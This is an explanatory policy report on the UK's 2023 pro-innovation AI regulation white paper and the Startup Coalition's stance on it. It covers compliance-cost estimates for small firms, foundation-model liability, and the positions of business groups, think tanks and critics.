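# The Startup Coalition's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

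## What did the government propose, and who is the Startup Coalition?

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on regulating artificial intelligence. White papers set out proposed policy before any law is made. The government planned no new regulator and, at least at first, no new law. Existing regulators in fields such as finance and data protection would apply a short list of common principles to AI within their fields. The public had until 21 June 2023 to comment. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group for technology startups that was called Coadec until that month, supported the light-touch design but worried about what compliance would cost small developers.

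### The white paper

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, with a foreword by Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state. It followed a July 2022 policy paper that drew comments from more than 130 people and organisations. Donelan argued that rushing to legislate would risk placing undue burdens on businesses, and the department added that rigid requirements would slow its response to changes in the technology.

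The government's central idea was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It calls this approach "context-based", though it is also known as "sector-led". In the government's example, a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used as part of a medical diagnosis. For the same reason, the government declined to label whole sectors or technologies as high-risk. It defined AI loosely, by two characteristics: "adaptivity", meaning that a system learns patterns from data and may do things its programmers did not foresee, and "autonomy", meaning that it can make decisions without a person's ongoing control. Regulators could refine the definition for their own fields.

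All of them would work from the same five cross-sectoral principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** A system should work reliably and securely throughout its life, and the people responsible for it should keep checking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** The relevant people should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI, and how the system reaches its decisions, in a degree of detail that matches the risk.
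- **Fairness.** A system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** There should be effective oversight of the system and clear lines of responsibility for it.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

The last of these is weaker than it sounds, because the department said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage. A person with a grievance would have to rely on existing law.

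Regulators would initially have no new legal obligation to act on the principles, and some had told officials that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider them. After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. A regulator would then have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still conclude that its sector needed no action on one of them. The duty would affect companies only indirectly. The government would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary approach was working.

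When many regulators share responsibility for AI, two of them may give a firm conflicting instructions, and no regulator will cover some risks. Businesses had already complained about this, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted that small firms had the most to lose, since a startup often lacks the resources both to work through complex rules and to build its product. It noted that the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. To address these problems, the department proposed a set of "central functions". Officials would evaluate the framework, keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, watch for new developments and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. They would also advise businesses and the public, and try to keep the UK's approach compatible with rules abroad. The government would perform these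 functions itself at first and consider later whether an independent body would perform them better.

It also promised a regulatory sandbox, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, already had one. The department said it had worked with more than 800 businesses and got them to market an estimated 40% faster. For AI, the government wanted to start with one industry and several regulators, and to have a team of experts advise each firm over several months. It might add a safe environment for testing products later. The first version would therefore have been closer to a free advice service than to a place where startups could test products under looser rules.

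The department did not settle who should be responsible when a product built on a foundation model does harm. Foundation models are trained on very large amounts of data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. A small number of organisations make them, and a much larger number of downstream developers, including many startups, build products on them. The department wrote that putting liability on a business that merely uses AI could stifle adoption, and that putting too much responsibility on the makers of foundation models would hamper innovation. It said it was too soon to decide and called specific regulation of foundation models premature, though it suggested it might require developers to report models above a certain size. For a small company whose product depends on someone else's model, the undecided question of responsibility was arguably the most consequential gap in the white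 paper.

### How it would work for one startup

A startup might sell software that reads application forms and shortlists candidates for a job. The department considered a nearly identical case, using a fictional firm named Good AI Recruitment Limited. It was concerned that such a tool may discriminate against groups that employers have tended not to pick in the past.

Three existing bodies would be involved. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) would look at discrimination, which the Equality Act 2010 already prohibits. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would look at how the tool handles applicants' personal data and whether it follows the data protection rules on fully automated decisions. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate oversees the recruitment business itself. The government would encourage the three to issue joint guidance on fairness, transparency and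 redress. The guidance might cover what information the startup should provide about its system, what checks it should run on its suppliers, how to detect and reduce bias, and how a rejected applicant could contest the result.

If the startup adapts the same scoring technology to rank loan applicants for lenders, the FCA replaces the employment inspectorate and applies its own rules on the fair treatment of customers. The EHRC and the ICO stay involved because discrimination and personal data are still at issue.

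In either case, the startup's legal duties would not change when the framework took effect, because equality law and data protection law already applied to it. It would gain guidance, which is very useful to a firm without a legal department if the regulators agree with one another, but much less so if each interprets "fairness" differently. The department saw this problem, since it asked in its consultation how to avoid overlapping or contradictory guidance from different regulators.

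### The consultation

The consultation ran for 12 weeks, from publication on 29 March to 21 June 2023, and contained 33 questions. Twelve offered fixed answers and the other 21 invited free text. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's formal reply the following February, gives the count:

| | Online survey | Email | Total |
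|---|---|---|---|
| Written responses received | 232 | 177 | 409 |
| Left after removing duplicates, blanks and spam | 209 | 150 | 359 |

Officials also spoke to 364 people in roundtables, workshops and meetings. One of the 19 roundtables dealt with the concerns of small businesses and another with the open-source community.

The largest share of written responses came from a category that combined industry, business, trade unions and trade associations. The department described no weighting by size, so a lobby group representing thousands of firms would have counted the same as one student. Of the 150 emailed submissions that officials kept, 84 did not follow the set questions. Officials read those for their content but left them out of the quantitative results. On 4 July, after the consultation had closed, the department corrected the wording of a question in an annex. It had asked whether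 making organisations disclose their use of AI would "adequately ensure" transparency, but should have asked whether this would "improve" it. Someone could easily think disclosure would improve transparency without thinking it would adequately ensure it. The 2024 summary nevertheless used the stronger, discarded wording when it reported majority agreement.

Neither "Startup Coalition" nor "Coadec" appears in the government's list of respondents, but the group could still have responded, because the list covers only people and organisations that used the online survey and consented to publication. The department did not name anyone who replied by email. The text of the group's submission does not appear to be public, so the evidence for its position is mostly other documents it issued around the same time.

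### The Startup Coalition

Mike Butcher, editor-at-large of the technology news site TechCrunch, and Jeff Lynn, co-founder of the online investment platform Seedrs, founded the group in 2010 as the Coalition for a Digital Economy (Coadec), according to Coadec and The Entrepreneurs Network's *Tech Startup Manifesto 2022*. In *Start-ups are at the heart of our growth story*, a column for the London newspaper City AM, Lynn recalled a time when tech startups were a "curious oddity" in a few pockets of East London and needed someone to speak for them in policy debates. The manifesto's demands, published a year before the white paper, included "Ensure future AI regulation supports startups."

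The executive director in 2023 was Dom Hallas, a former civil servant in the government's Brexit department. He had held the post since at least 2018, when the group announced seven new board members. According to FF News' *Coadec, the Policy Voice of Britain's Tech Startups*, they included the public policy director of the payments firm Transferwise, the chairman of Bloomberg London, a Conservative member of the European Parliament and an academic from the Oxford Internet Institute.

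The name changed nine days before the consultation closed. FinTech Alliance's *Coadec rebrands as the Startup Coalition* (2023), a news item of 13 June, reports that Lynn and Hallas had revealed the new name the previous evening at an event with Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister. Lynn's column mentions an expanded board but no change of purpose. The organisation's documents from that spring and summer may therefore carry either name.

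In mid-2023, the Startup Coalition told a House of Commons committee, in written evidence on a bill about competition in digital markets, that it had over 2,000 startups "in our network", the same number it had given in 2022. "Network" is a vaguer term than "membership", and the group did not explain what a startup had to do to belong. The count has since grown to over 2,500 startups and investors in a later submission to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, and to over 4,000 startups in FounderHub's *Get to know*, an undated profile in the group's own words.

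The group had good access to government. It represented startups on the Digital Economy Council, a government advisory body, and Hallas also sat on the Tech & Telecoms Trade Advisory Group, according to *Dom Hallas*, a London Tech Week speaker biography. Lynn credited the group with influence over several policies, including the Future Fund (a pandemic-era investment scheme for startups), a visa for fast-growing companies, and the last-minute acquisition of Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm in March 2023, the same month as the white paper. This is the lobby group's own account, and Lynn offered no evidence of how much it had contributed to any of them.

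The Startup Coalition had good relations with ministers but was less positive about regulators. Its evidence to the Commons committee cites its research, in which 60% of investors thought regulators had a "basic understanding" of tech startups and 22% thought they had none. This finding was awkward for the group because it supported the plan to leave AI to existing regulators.

It is unclear who funded the group in 2023. It described itself as independent, but its 2022 manifesto, 2023 evidence and later FounderHub profile name no funders in describing the group, and no list of them for 2023 appears to be public. An older article on FinSMEs, a startup news site, described Coadec as a non-profit with sponsorship from Google, the software company Intuit, TechHub and iHorizon. The article dates from Guy Levin's time as director, probably before the 2015 general election. Out-Law News' *Government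 policy should be to support 'disruptive innovation', says tech start-up body*, apparently from the same period, also names Google as a backer, alongside venture capitalists, developers and angel investors.

Google's sponsorship from around 2015 is weak evidence of a connection in 2023. A continuing connection would matter because Google develops foundation models, and its interests could differ from those of startups over who is liable when a product goes wrong. The group's positions in other debates are inconclusive. It supported the overall purpose of the digital markets bill, which was aimed at the largest technology firms, but asked the government to raise from 15% to 25% the shareholding at which those firms must report a purchase, so that ordinary venture investments would not have to be reported. That change would have suited both startups seeking investment and the large firms. In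 its later submission to the CMA, the Startup Coalition welcomed closer scrutiny of the cloud computing market, where Google is one of the main sellers.

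## What did the Startup Coalition argue, and does the argument hold?

The Startup Coalition thought complicated rules hurt small firms most, so the UK should leave AI to its existing regulators and make sure they were good at the job. The group's submission is not public, so this account of its position relies on two reports it published before and after the consultation, in July 2022 and October 2023. They are good evidence of what the group wanted in general, but weaker evidence of how it answered the government's 33 questions.

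### The 2022 report

For the earlier report, *What do AI startups want from regulation?*, de Coverley Veale, Hallas and Friedlander (2022) surveyed AI startups and interviewed founders and investors about the main proposals in the EU's draft AI Act. The draft would ban a few uses of AI and impose detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems and much lighter ones on everything else. They found "deep reservations" about every proposal they polled, and saw in this "a real Brexit opportunity" for the UK. The finding concerns attitudes more than costs, because a founder can have deep reservations about a rule and still be able to afford to comply with it.

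The Startup Coalition also called startups the "litmus test" for AI rules, arguing that rules which fail startups will hurt the whole industry. This is partly right, because a large company can probably follow any rule that a five-person company can. But a rule that startups cannot follow might leave large firms unharmed, or even help them by removing competitors. The sector as a whole suffers only if it depends on startups for new ideas, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. The test also leaves out how the rules affect the people they protect.

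The report put the group's network at over 2,500 startups, but a year later the group gave MPs a figure of 2,000, so these counts are evidently rough.

### The 2023 roadmap

*The UK's AI Startup Roadmap* appeared on 26 October 2023, six days before the government's AI Safety Summit. The Startup Coalition wrote it with two think tanks, Onward and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, after three months of group discussions, interviews and policy dinners. The Tony Blair Institute said more than 50 founders had contributed.

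The roadmap welcomed the white paper's sector-led approach. Four of its 13 recommendations concern regulation, and Simpson, in *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, gives them in full:

- Make the sectoral approach work by increasing regulators' capacity as quickly as possible.
- Work with regulators to issue AI-specific guidance on intermediary liability, digital competition, copyright and other subjects.
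- Work with like-minded countries towards similar rules after the summit.
- Speed up the plans for sandboxes and make sure there is a central one that several regulators share.

In these requests, the Startup Coalition mostly asks the government to carry out its own plan faster and with more money. None of them would remove a rule. Founders thought the white paper's 12-month timetable for a sandbox was too slow, and they expected the government to miss it. In January 2026, according to MLex's *UK should rush out AI sandboxes to allow startups to flourish* (2026), the group was still urging ministers to move faster, this time on a newer sandbox scheme, the AI Growth Lab.

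Founders mainly feared that the government's growing interest in AI safety would lead to over-regulation that would "stifle the sector". Some also thought it would make the UK less attractive to talented people. They also worried that regulators would insist on explainable models at the expense of accurate ones, which would leave products "dumbed down". The white paper had already partly addressed this concern, because its transparency principle called only for explanation in proportion to the risk.

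The four recommendations leave out some of the consultation's most important questions. They do not mention the statutory duty on regulators. The group's dislike of burdens suggests that it would have opposed the duty, but its wish for more capable regulators suggests that it would have supported it, so its position is unclear. The recommendations also do not settle who should be liable when a product built on a foundation model does harm. "Intermediary liability" usually refers to a platform's responsibility for what its users post, which is a different problem.

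### The compliance-burden argument

The reasoning behind these requests is roughly that some costs of regulation are about the same for every firm, so they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A firm has to read the rules, work out which apply, test its product and write the documentation, and it may need a lawyer. If all this cost £50,000, to use an illustrative figure, it would be 10% of revenue for a firm with sales of £500,000 and 0.1% for a firm with sales of £50 million.

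The small firm also has fewer people to spare. The engineer who writes the documentation would probably otherwise have built the next feature. Some founders will give up or move abroad, and others will never start. Large companies then face less competition, and customers have fewer products to choose from. On this argument, the government should keep the rules light, or at least make them cheap to follow.

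American startups make the same case. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026) describes a June 2026 roundtable in New York where guests warned that badly designed regulation would leave the industry to the biggest companies. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, sponsored the event.

The arithmetic is correct if the cost is fixed, but it matters in practice only if the cost is large. The conclusion also needs a premise about benefits, because a rule can be much harder on small firms than on large ones and still be worth having. For example, a hiring tool that discriminates does the same harm to a rejected applicant however many people its maker employs.

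### The government's estimate

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had tried to estimate the burden in its *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), which compares the white paper's approach with a central AI regulator that would enforce rules like those in the EU's draft AI Act. DSIT agreed that its own approach would be "relatively more expensive for smaller firms". But it estimated the cost to a small business at £990, which it considered too little to affect competition.

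That figure has two parts. DSIT assumed that one employee of a small AI firm would read a 60-page document at three minutes a page, which comes to £109 at £36.45 an hour. It then added an annual compliance cost of £3,698 for each high-risk AI system and £330 for each lower-risk system that interacts with people. Under the EU-style law, those annual costs would be £36,981 and £3,305. DSIT also assumed that small firms would have two systems each and large firms ten, and that about 8% of businesses would provide high-risk systems.

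The £990 thus seems to be an average over many small firms, most of which sell nothing high-risk. A startup that sells hiring software would be in a much worse position, because the EU's draft treated such software as high-risk. Applying DSIT's assumptions to some imaginary firms gives the following first-year costs, with the share of revenue in brackets:

| Firm | White paper | EU-style law |
|---|---|---|
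| Revenue £500,000, two systems of average risk | £990 (0.2%) | about £8,800 (1.8%) |
| Revenue £500,000, two high-risk systems | about £7,500 (1.5%) | about £74,200 (14.8%) |
| Revenue £50 million, ten high-risk systems | about £39,200 (0.08%) | about £373,700 (0.7%) |

For high-risk products, the small firm pays about 20 times as large a share of its revenue as the large one. That is a serious disadvantage, but much smaller than the 100-fold gap in the £50,000 example, because larger firms have more systems to check. On these numbers, the compliance-burden argument is strong against applying an EU-style law to a small firm with high-risk products. The white paper would cost most startups less than a new laptop, so the argument against it is fairly weak.

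But DSIT had no data on what firms would spend to follow non-binding principles, so it assumed the most important number, setting it at 10% of the estimated EU cost. It also assumed that 10% of businesses that use AI would take action under its own approach, compared with 40% under the EU-style law. These assumptions account for most of the difference between its estimates of the annual cost to business, which were £29.7 million under its own approach and £834.3 million under the EU-style law. DSIT also left out the cost of legal advice and training, and it asked consultation respondents for better figures.

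The estimate is also one-sided, because DSIT estimated the cost of compliance but not the monetary value of preventing harm. It expected the EU-style option to benefit consumers more than any other option it considered. It also wrote that neither theory nor evidence settles whether more regulation helps or hurts innovation.

DSIT relied partly on government-commissioned consultants, Frontier Economics, whose *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023) models a central AI regulator and an adapted version of the sectoral system. Frontier Economics estimated that the central regulator could cost the UK £3 billion more in AI revenue between 2023 and 2032, or about £300 million a year. This estimate supports the Startup Coalition less than it appears to, because product bans reduce the market far more than compliance costs do in the model, so most of the £3 billion probably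 doesn't come from paperwork. Frontier Economics also found that regulation could recover some of the lost revenue if it made consumers trust AI more, and warned that the evidence on many of these questions was thin.

### What startups expected

The Startup Coalition's fears about the EU's approach match the results of a larger European survey. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (appliedAI, 2022) covers 15 venture capital firms and 113 startups from countries including Germany, France and Poland. The startups answered in October and November 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft.

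Burges Salmon's *EU AI Act how will startups be impacted* summarises the results. About half of the startups expected compliance to cost between €160,000 and €330,000, and another 19% expected to pay more. The startups estimated that at least a third of the AI systems would be high-risk, whereas the European Commission had predicted between 5% and 15%. Sixteen percent of the startups would consider giving up AI development or leaving the EU.

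If the startups were right about the costs, DSIT's estimate of £36,981 for a high-risk system was several times too low, although a firm's total bill is not quite comparable to the cost of one system. The share of high-risk systems matters less for the UK's plan, because raising it from 8% to 33% in DSIT's calculation would bring the average cost for a small firm under the white paper to only about £2,800.

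Surveys like this one show what founders believe. The finding that a third of systems would be high-risk is informative even if it is wrong, because it means either that the Commission had underestimated the reach of its law or that founders could not tell whether the law applied to them. Either would be expensive. But the respondents were predicting the cost of an unfinished law, and they had an interest in weakening it. Founders who were worried about the law may also have been more likely to reply. The 16% who said they would consider leaving amounts to about 18 companies, and it is much easier to say this than to leave.

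Science Business' *Sprawling AI Act may deprive European start-ups of investment* reports that a minority of the startups that responded expected no effect or even a benefit, for example because they could advertise how explainable their products were. Some investors who specialise in AI welcomed the discipline.

A 2023 UK survey by another trade body, the Data & Marketing Association, had a very different result. Research Live's *AI regulation needed to support innovation, says DMA* reports that 43% of small and medium-sized businesses did not plan to innovate with AI because they lacked confidence in the safeguards. The association concluded that more regulation would encourage innovation. Its survey covered only 101 business decision-makers, so it is no better as evidence than the startup survey. The two results are compatible, though, because companies that sell AI may want fewer rules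 even if companies deciding whether to buy it want more.

The full report on the European survey, Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), rejects the obvious compromise of exempting small firms, because startups want to grow and would have to redo their work once they passed the threshold. DSIT decided against exempting even medium-sized businesses, because a firm's size does not determine how risky its product is. A law that covered only large businesses would apply to 0.1% or 0.2% of firms in the digital sector.

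Records of what startups have spent would be much better evidence than any of these forecasts. None seem to be public for the UK, and the EU's experience is still hard to interpret. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes slow progress on the technical standards that firms need in order to comply, and delays setting up national enforcement authorities.

It is also unclear how much compliance matters compared with a startup's other problems. The Startup Coalition's own roadmap listed regulation last of four challenges, after capital, talent and computing power, and raising money was founders' top concern. In Perspective Economics' *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023*, a government-commissioned survey of 297 UK AI firms, 53% called access to equity a major barrier to growth. Tech Nation's *UK AI Sector Spotlight 2025* names capital and talent as founders'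 two most significant obstacles. Regulation can make it harder to raise money if investors worry about it. But a government that could do only one thing to help AI startups should probably not have chosen AI rules.

### Would a single law be cheaper?

Critics of the sector-led approach can use the compliance-burden argument against it. If small firms struggle to understand rules, several regulators may be worse for them than one clear law. The startup that sells hiring software already answers to three bodies, and DSIT counted at least 18 legal frameworks that indirectly govern AI in the UK. Academics at the University of Bristol, in *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (2023), disputed the government's claim that its principles would turn this patchwork into a clear and unified framework.

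DSIT's own work partly supports the critics. DSIT expected a central regulator to bring businesses "significant benefits" in clarity and certainty. Its £109 estimate for reading covers one document of the white paper's length and none of the guidance that regulators would later write. Each extra document of that length would add only another £109, but contradictory guidance could cost far more. If the data protection regulator wants a firm to collect less information about applicants and the equality regulator wants it to collect enough to check for bias, the firm may have to pay a lawyer and then redesign its product.

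The best reply is that an AI law would add to existing laws. Equality law and data protection law would still apply to hiring software, so the startup would have the same regulators as before and probably a new one. European startups say roughly this has happened to them. The EU has a single AI Act, but the European AI Forum, in its lobbying document *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), complains of overlapping transparency duties, duplicate paperwork and enforcement that differs between countries.

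A separate British approach saves exporters less, because those with customers in the EU have to follow the AI Act whatever the UK does. DSIT reported that 51% of UK AI businesses export. The Startup Coalition's request for international convergence therefore makes sense, although convergence with the EU could bring in some of the rules its members disliked.

On cost alone, the sector-led approach still looks better for most startups, provided that regulators coordinate and understand the technology. Both conditions were doubtful in 2023. The group's own research had found that most investors thought regulators had only a basic understanding of tech startups, and its requests for more regulatory capacity and a shared sandbox suggest that it knew how important these conditions were.

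### Would duties on model makers help startups?

Another objection is that some regulation would reduce the burden on startups. Many UK startups use other companies' models through an online interface. They cannot inspect the training data and can test the model only in limited ways. If a customer or regulator asks whether the model is safe, the startup can do little more than repeat what the maker has said. If the law required the maker to test the model and share the results, one well-funded company would do the work once, instead of hundreds of small companies each doing it badly.

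Startup lobby groups in Europe have opposed such duties. Allied for Startups' *AI Act Open Letter* (2023) argues that the duties would create legal uncertainty, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use by which to judge its risk, and would raise barriers for startups that want to build models themselves. The group's *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey*, a summary of the appliedAI results, reports that 45% of startups considered their system to be general-purpose AI. The group expected many of them to come under rules written with large companies in mind.

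The reply has some merit. DSIT noted that medium-sized firms, not only giants, develop foundation models. Developers could also raise their prices to cover the cost of the duties, or use their contracts to push responsibility back onto customers. But the 45% figure reflects startups' views of their own products, and a firm that builds a flexible chatbot on someone else's model is not in the same position as the firm that trained it. A size threshold would deal with most of the problem. The white paper had already suggested one for reporting large models, and a threshold for testing duties could exempt nearly every startup while covering the models most of them depend on.

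Well-targeted duties on the largest model makers would probably benefit a typical downstream developer on balance. The compliance-burden argument supports such duties, because it implies that fixed costs should fall on the firms best able to bear them. Oddly, the roadmap's regulatory recommendations did not include them.

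## Who sided with the Startup Coalition, and who opposed it?

Many groups, including the main business groups that responded to the white paper, shared the Startup Coalition's view that existing regulators should handle AI. At least one of the white paper's harshest critics agreed that a new AI regulator would be a mistake. But few of these groups worked with the Startup Coalition on AI, and one that did, the Tony Blair Institute, wanted considerably more regulation than the roadmap it helped to write proposed.

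### Partners in the AI Project

The three organisations behind the October 2023 roadmap called their alliance the AI Project. At the launch, Hallas described the government's work on AI safety as "vital" but said startups had other problems too. Allan Nixon, Onward's head of science and technology, made a similar point. Four of the roadmap's 13 recommendations concern AI rules, but Nixon didn't mention regulation, so it is hard to tell what else Onward wanted from those rules.

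The Blair Institute had already set out its position in *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), a joint paper by its founder Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. It was published on 13 June, eight days before the consultation closed. Blair and Hague wanted the UK to diverge from the EU and have a "relatively less regulated" AI industry, which would have pleased most startups. But they also wanted an AI regulator "in the medium term", which the white paper had ruled out.

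The regulator would rely on a new national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test the most capable models and work out how to control them. To show what this might cost, Blair and Hague pointed to DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year. AI companies might at first submit their models for inspection voluntarily and later be required to by law. Blair and Hague also wanted governments to discuss international bans on some capabilities, such as AI copying itself without human help.

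Most startups would have noticed little of this, because the testing was aimed at the most capable models. Some might have gained, since the paper proposed a public computing resource that would let startups and researchers adapt advanced models cheaply. But anyone who wanted a lot of computing power would have had to show they would use it responsibly.

The two positions are compatible if the UK has light rules for most firms and strict ones for a few. The roadmap includes only the light rules. The partners probably included only what they agreed on, so the roadmap is poor evidence that the institute had stopped supporting a regulator or that the Startup Coalition had accepted one.

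The Tony Blair Institute later became more cautious about regulation. In 2023, Blair and Hague had wanted research and regulation to be almost inseparable. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, the Tony Blair Institute later warned against "too much, too soon" and advised the government not to turn the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, into a regulator. People from Anthropic and Microsoft contributed to the later report.

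### Allied for Startups

The Startup Coalition also represented the UK on the board of Allied for Startups, an international association of startup lobby groups. However, the association was lobbying over a different law, the EU's AI Act. In *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups*, dated 12 June 2023, it asked the European Parliament to keep the Act's "horizontal and risk-based approach", meaning one law for AI in every sector. The UK white paper rejected a single law of this kind.

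Startups in Brussels and London probably didn't disagree so sharply about what they wanted. The EU was going to pass a horizontal law whether or not startups liked it, so Allied for Startups asked for a version they could accept. It wanted free sandboxes with similar rules across the EU, and it wanted high-risk products that had met all the requirements by the end of a sandbox to be presumed legal. It also welcomed the idea of an EU body for AI governance, provided it had enough staff and money.

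Its requests for better sandboxes and more consultation with startups resemble the Startup Coalition's. It also opposed heavy requirements for foundation models, arguing that many startups rely on these models.

### Other business groups

Several larger business groups took similar positions, though as far as the public record shows, they didn't coordinate with the Startup Coalition. One was UK Finance, the trade body for banks and other financial firms, which has more than 300 members. In its *AI Whitepaper* (2023), it preferred guidance from sector regulators to a single AI law covering all sectors, because guidance is easier to change. Its members already had a large regulator of their own, so they had less reason than most firms to worry about gaps in regulation.

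The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) went further, opposing the statutory duty in its paper *AI regulation*. It argued that regulators already had strong mandates and that a further legal obligation could make them less flexible. It proposed an "AI Governance Hub" inside government instead. The hub would be the first point of contact for businesses with questions and would coordinate regulators, but would have no enforcement powers. The CBI also wanted a sixth principle, on growth, and opposed any general requirement to tell people when a firm is using AI.

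The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to the UK Consultation* (2023) is more general. The chamber argued that compliance would burden small firms and said any AI rules should build on the work of existing sector regulators. But it also warned, as a critic of the sector-led approach could have, that rules more fragmented than the EU's would put the UK at a disadvantage.

techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had some claim to have shaped the white paper. In techUK's *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023), it said the decision to coordinate existing regulators reflected its own recommendations. It also responded to the consultation, as it mentioned the following February in techUK's *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI*, but the response itself does not appear to be public.

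The best evidence of its views that summer comes from its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, who spoke to a parliamentary group on 13 June. The Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) has a transcript. Walker supported a "federated" approach, with many regulators, but said everybody kept coming back to whether foundation models needed "harder regulation", and that the white paper was already behind the debate on this question. Walker did not ask for a law.

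| Group | New AI regulator | Statutory duty | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup Coalition (roadmap) | Prefers existing regulators | No recommendation | No recommendation for duties on their makers |
| CBI | Opposes one; wants a hub without enforcement powers | Opposes it | Wants liability guidance, starting with generative AI |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Wants to build on existing regulators | Does not mention it | Does not mention them |
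| techUK (public statements, March and June 2023) | Prefers existing regulators | No position | Thinks the white paper is behind the debate |

The agreement is clearest on the first question, and there is little on the other two. It also comes from fewer independent sources than appear in the table, because the CBI consulted techUK, an affiliated body, and endorsed its answers on legal responsibility, foundation models and sandboxes.

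### Where startups and large firms part

Startups and large model makers can both support light regulation, but for different reasons. Startups want to save money on compliance. Large model makers may want that too, but they also benefit if their customers are liable when something goes wrong. Some regulation could also benefit large model makers. Air Street Press, which publishes an AI investor's views, argued that big companies are happy to advocate licences for AI models because they know licences would hold back open-source competitors.

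David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute, told the same parliamentary group as Walker that the white paper treated the private sector as "a kind of monolith". He wanted large companies to face more legal control because small ones depend on them for data, computing power and software.

Businesses made similar points at the government's industry roundtables, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Some said small companies could not afford good datasets, so they had to depend on market leaders or use worse data. Some wanted legal responsibility to fall earlier in a product's development, while others feared that this would seriously harm open-source developers, who can't foresee every use of their code. They disagreed on whether licences for foundation models would make AI safer or just concentrate the market. Some wanted a new AI regulator, or at least a lead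 one, so the large associations did not speak for every business.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee later shared the worry about market power. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that the committee saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee.

Startups compete with large technology firms and rent models from them, but many founders and investors also hope to sell their companies to those firms. In its evidence on the digital markets bill, the Startup Coalition supported more competition but wanted the competition regulator to be more relaxed about acquisitions. As an example of a bad intervention, it cited the abandoned merger of two investment platforms, Crowdcube and Seedrs. The evidence does not mention that Jeff Lynn co-founded both Seedrs and the Startup Coalition.

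On copyright, startups and large developers have been on the same side. In *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI*, a City AM article from after January 2025, the deputy heads of the Startup Coalition and techUK jointly called for copyright rules at least as favourable to AI companies as those of competing countries. Many writers, musicians and publishers want stronger protection. In 2023, several creative organisations sent the government identical or nearly identical responses about copyright.

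### The case against the white paper

The most serious objection was that regulators could not enforce the principles. In *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, five law academics at the University of Bristol pointed out that the government had not mapped each regulator's responsibilities and powers. Without that map, nobody could know whether existing regulators would cover the risks, and the academics saw clear signs that they wouldn't, particularly in policing. The government was also planning to change some of the laws it was relying on, so even an accurate map might soon have been out of date.

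They added that the five principles were too vague to enforce, that regulators lacked digital skills, and that government control of the central functions could weaken regulators' independence. They thought the white paper put innovation first and treated public trust mainly as a way to get more people to use AI.

Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, told the parliamentary group that, for example, no specific regulator is responsible for making sure that AI in job interviews is safe and fair. The white paper's hiring example involved three bodies, but two cover the whole economy, and the third oversees recruitment agencies and so might not reach an employer that uses the software itself. Bennett also wanted regulators to be able to make companies disclose how their systems work.

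Leslie's evidence helps explain why the principles would be unequal in practice. A regulator can enforce fairness through the Equality Act, and many laws already deal with safety, but Leslie argued that transparency, accountability and redress have no similar basis in law. This is slightly overstated, because data protection law includes duties of transparency and accountability, though only where a system uses personal data. The UKRI TAS Hub's *AI Regulation Proposals*, from an academic programme on autonomous systems, suggested a statutory approach for critical uses of AI, with rights and routes to redress.

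Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation whose work on online harms had influenced the Online Safety Bill, agreed with the government that a new AI regulator would create confusion. But it called the "wait and see" approach "fundamentally flawed". It argued that AI was spreading so quickly that harms would become entrenched before regulators had the evidence they needed to act. It also worried that regulators lacked the legal powers to share evidence, so one might never learn what another had found about the same product.

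Carnegie UK wanted the government to adopt a version of the precautionary principle that British officials had worked out in 2002. Regulators would act when there was good reason to expect harm but too much uncertainty to measure the risk. Companies could usually carry on, but under supervision. Someone can find a good reason to fear some harm from almost any new technology, though, and Carnegie UK did not say which AI products would meet this test.

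Carnegie UK also wanted the government to enforce the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and fund the safety regulator properly. The Act requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies something for use at work to test it for safety as necessary, and the government confirmed in 2018 that this applies to AI. Carnegie UK liked the rule partly because the cost of testing falls on whoever creates the risk. A startup that builds on another company's model might benefit if the model's maker had to do more testing, but the startup is a supplier too, so it would also have to test its own product. And a health and safety law would do little about a hiring tool that discriminates.

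Other critics thought the government was listening to the wrong people. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, complained that the white paper acknowledged that public opinion matters but did not explain how anyone would collect it or make regulators and companies act on it. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, pointed readers to a rival document from June 2023, *Key principles for an alternative AI White Paper*.

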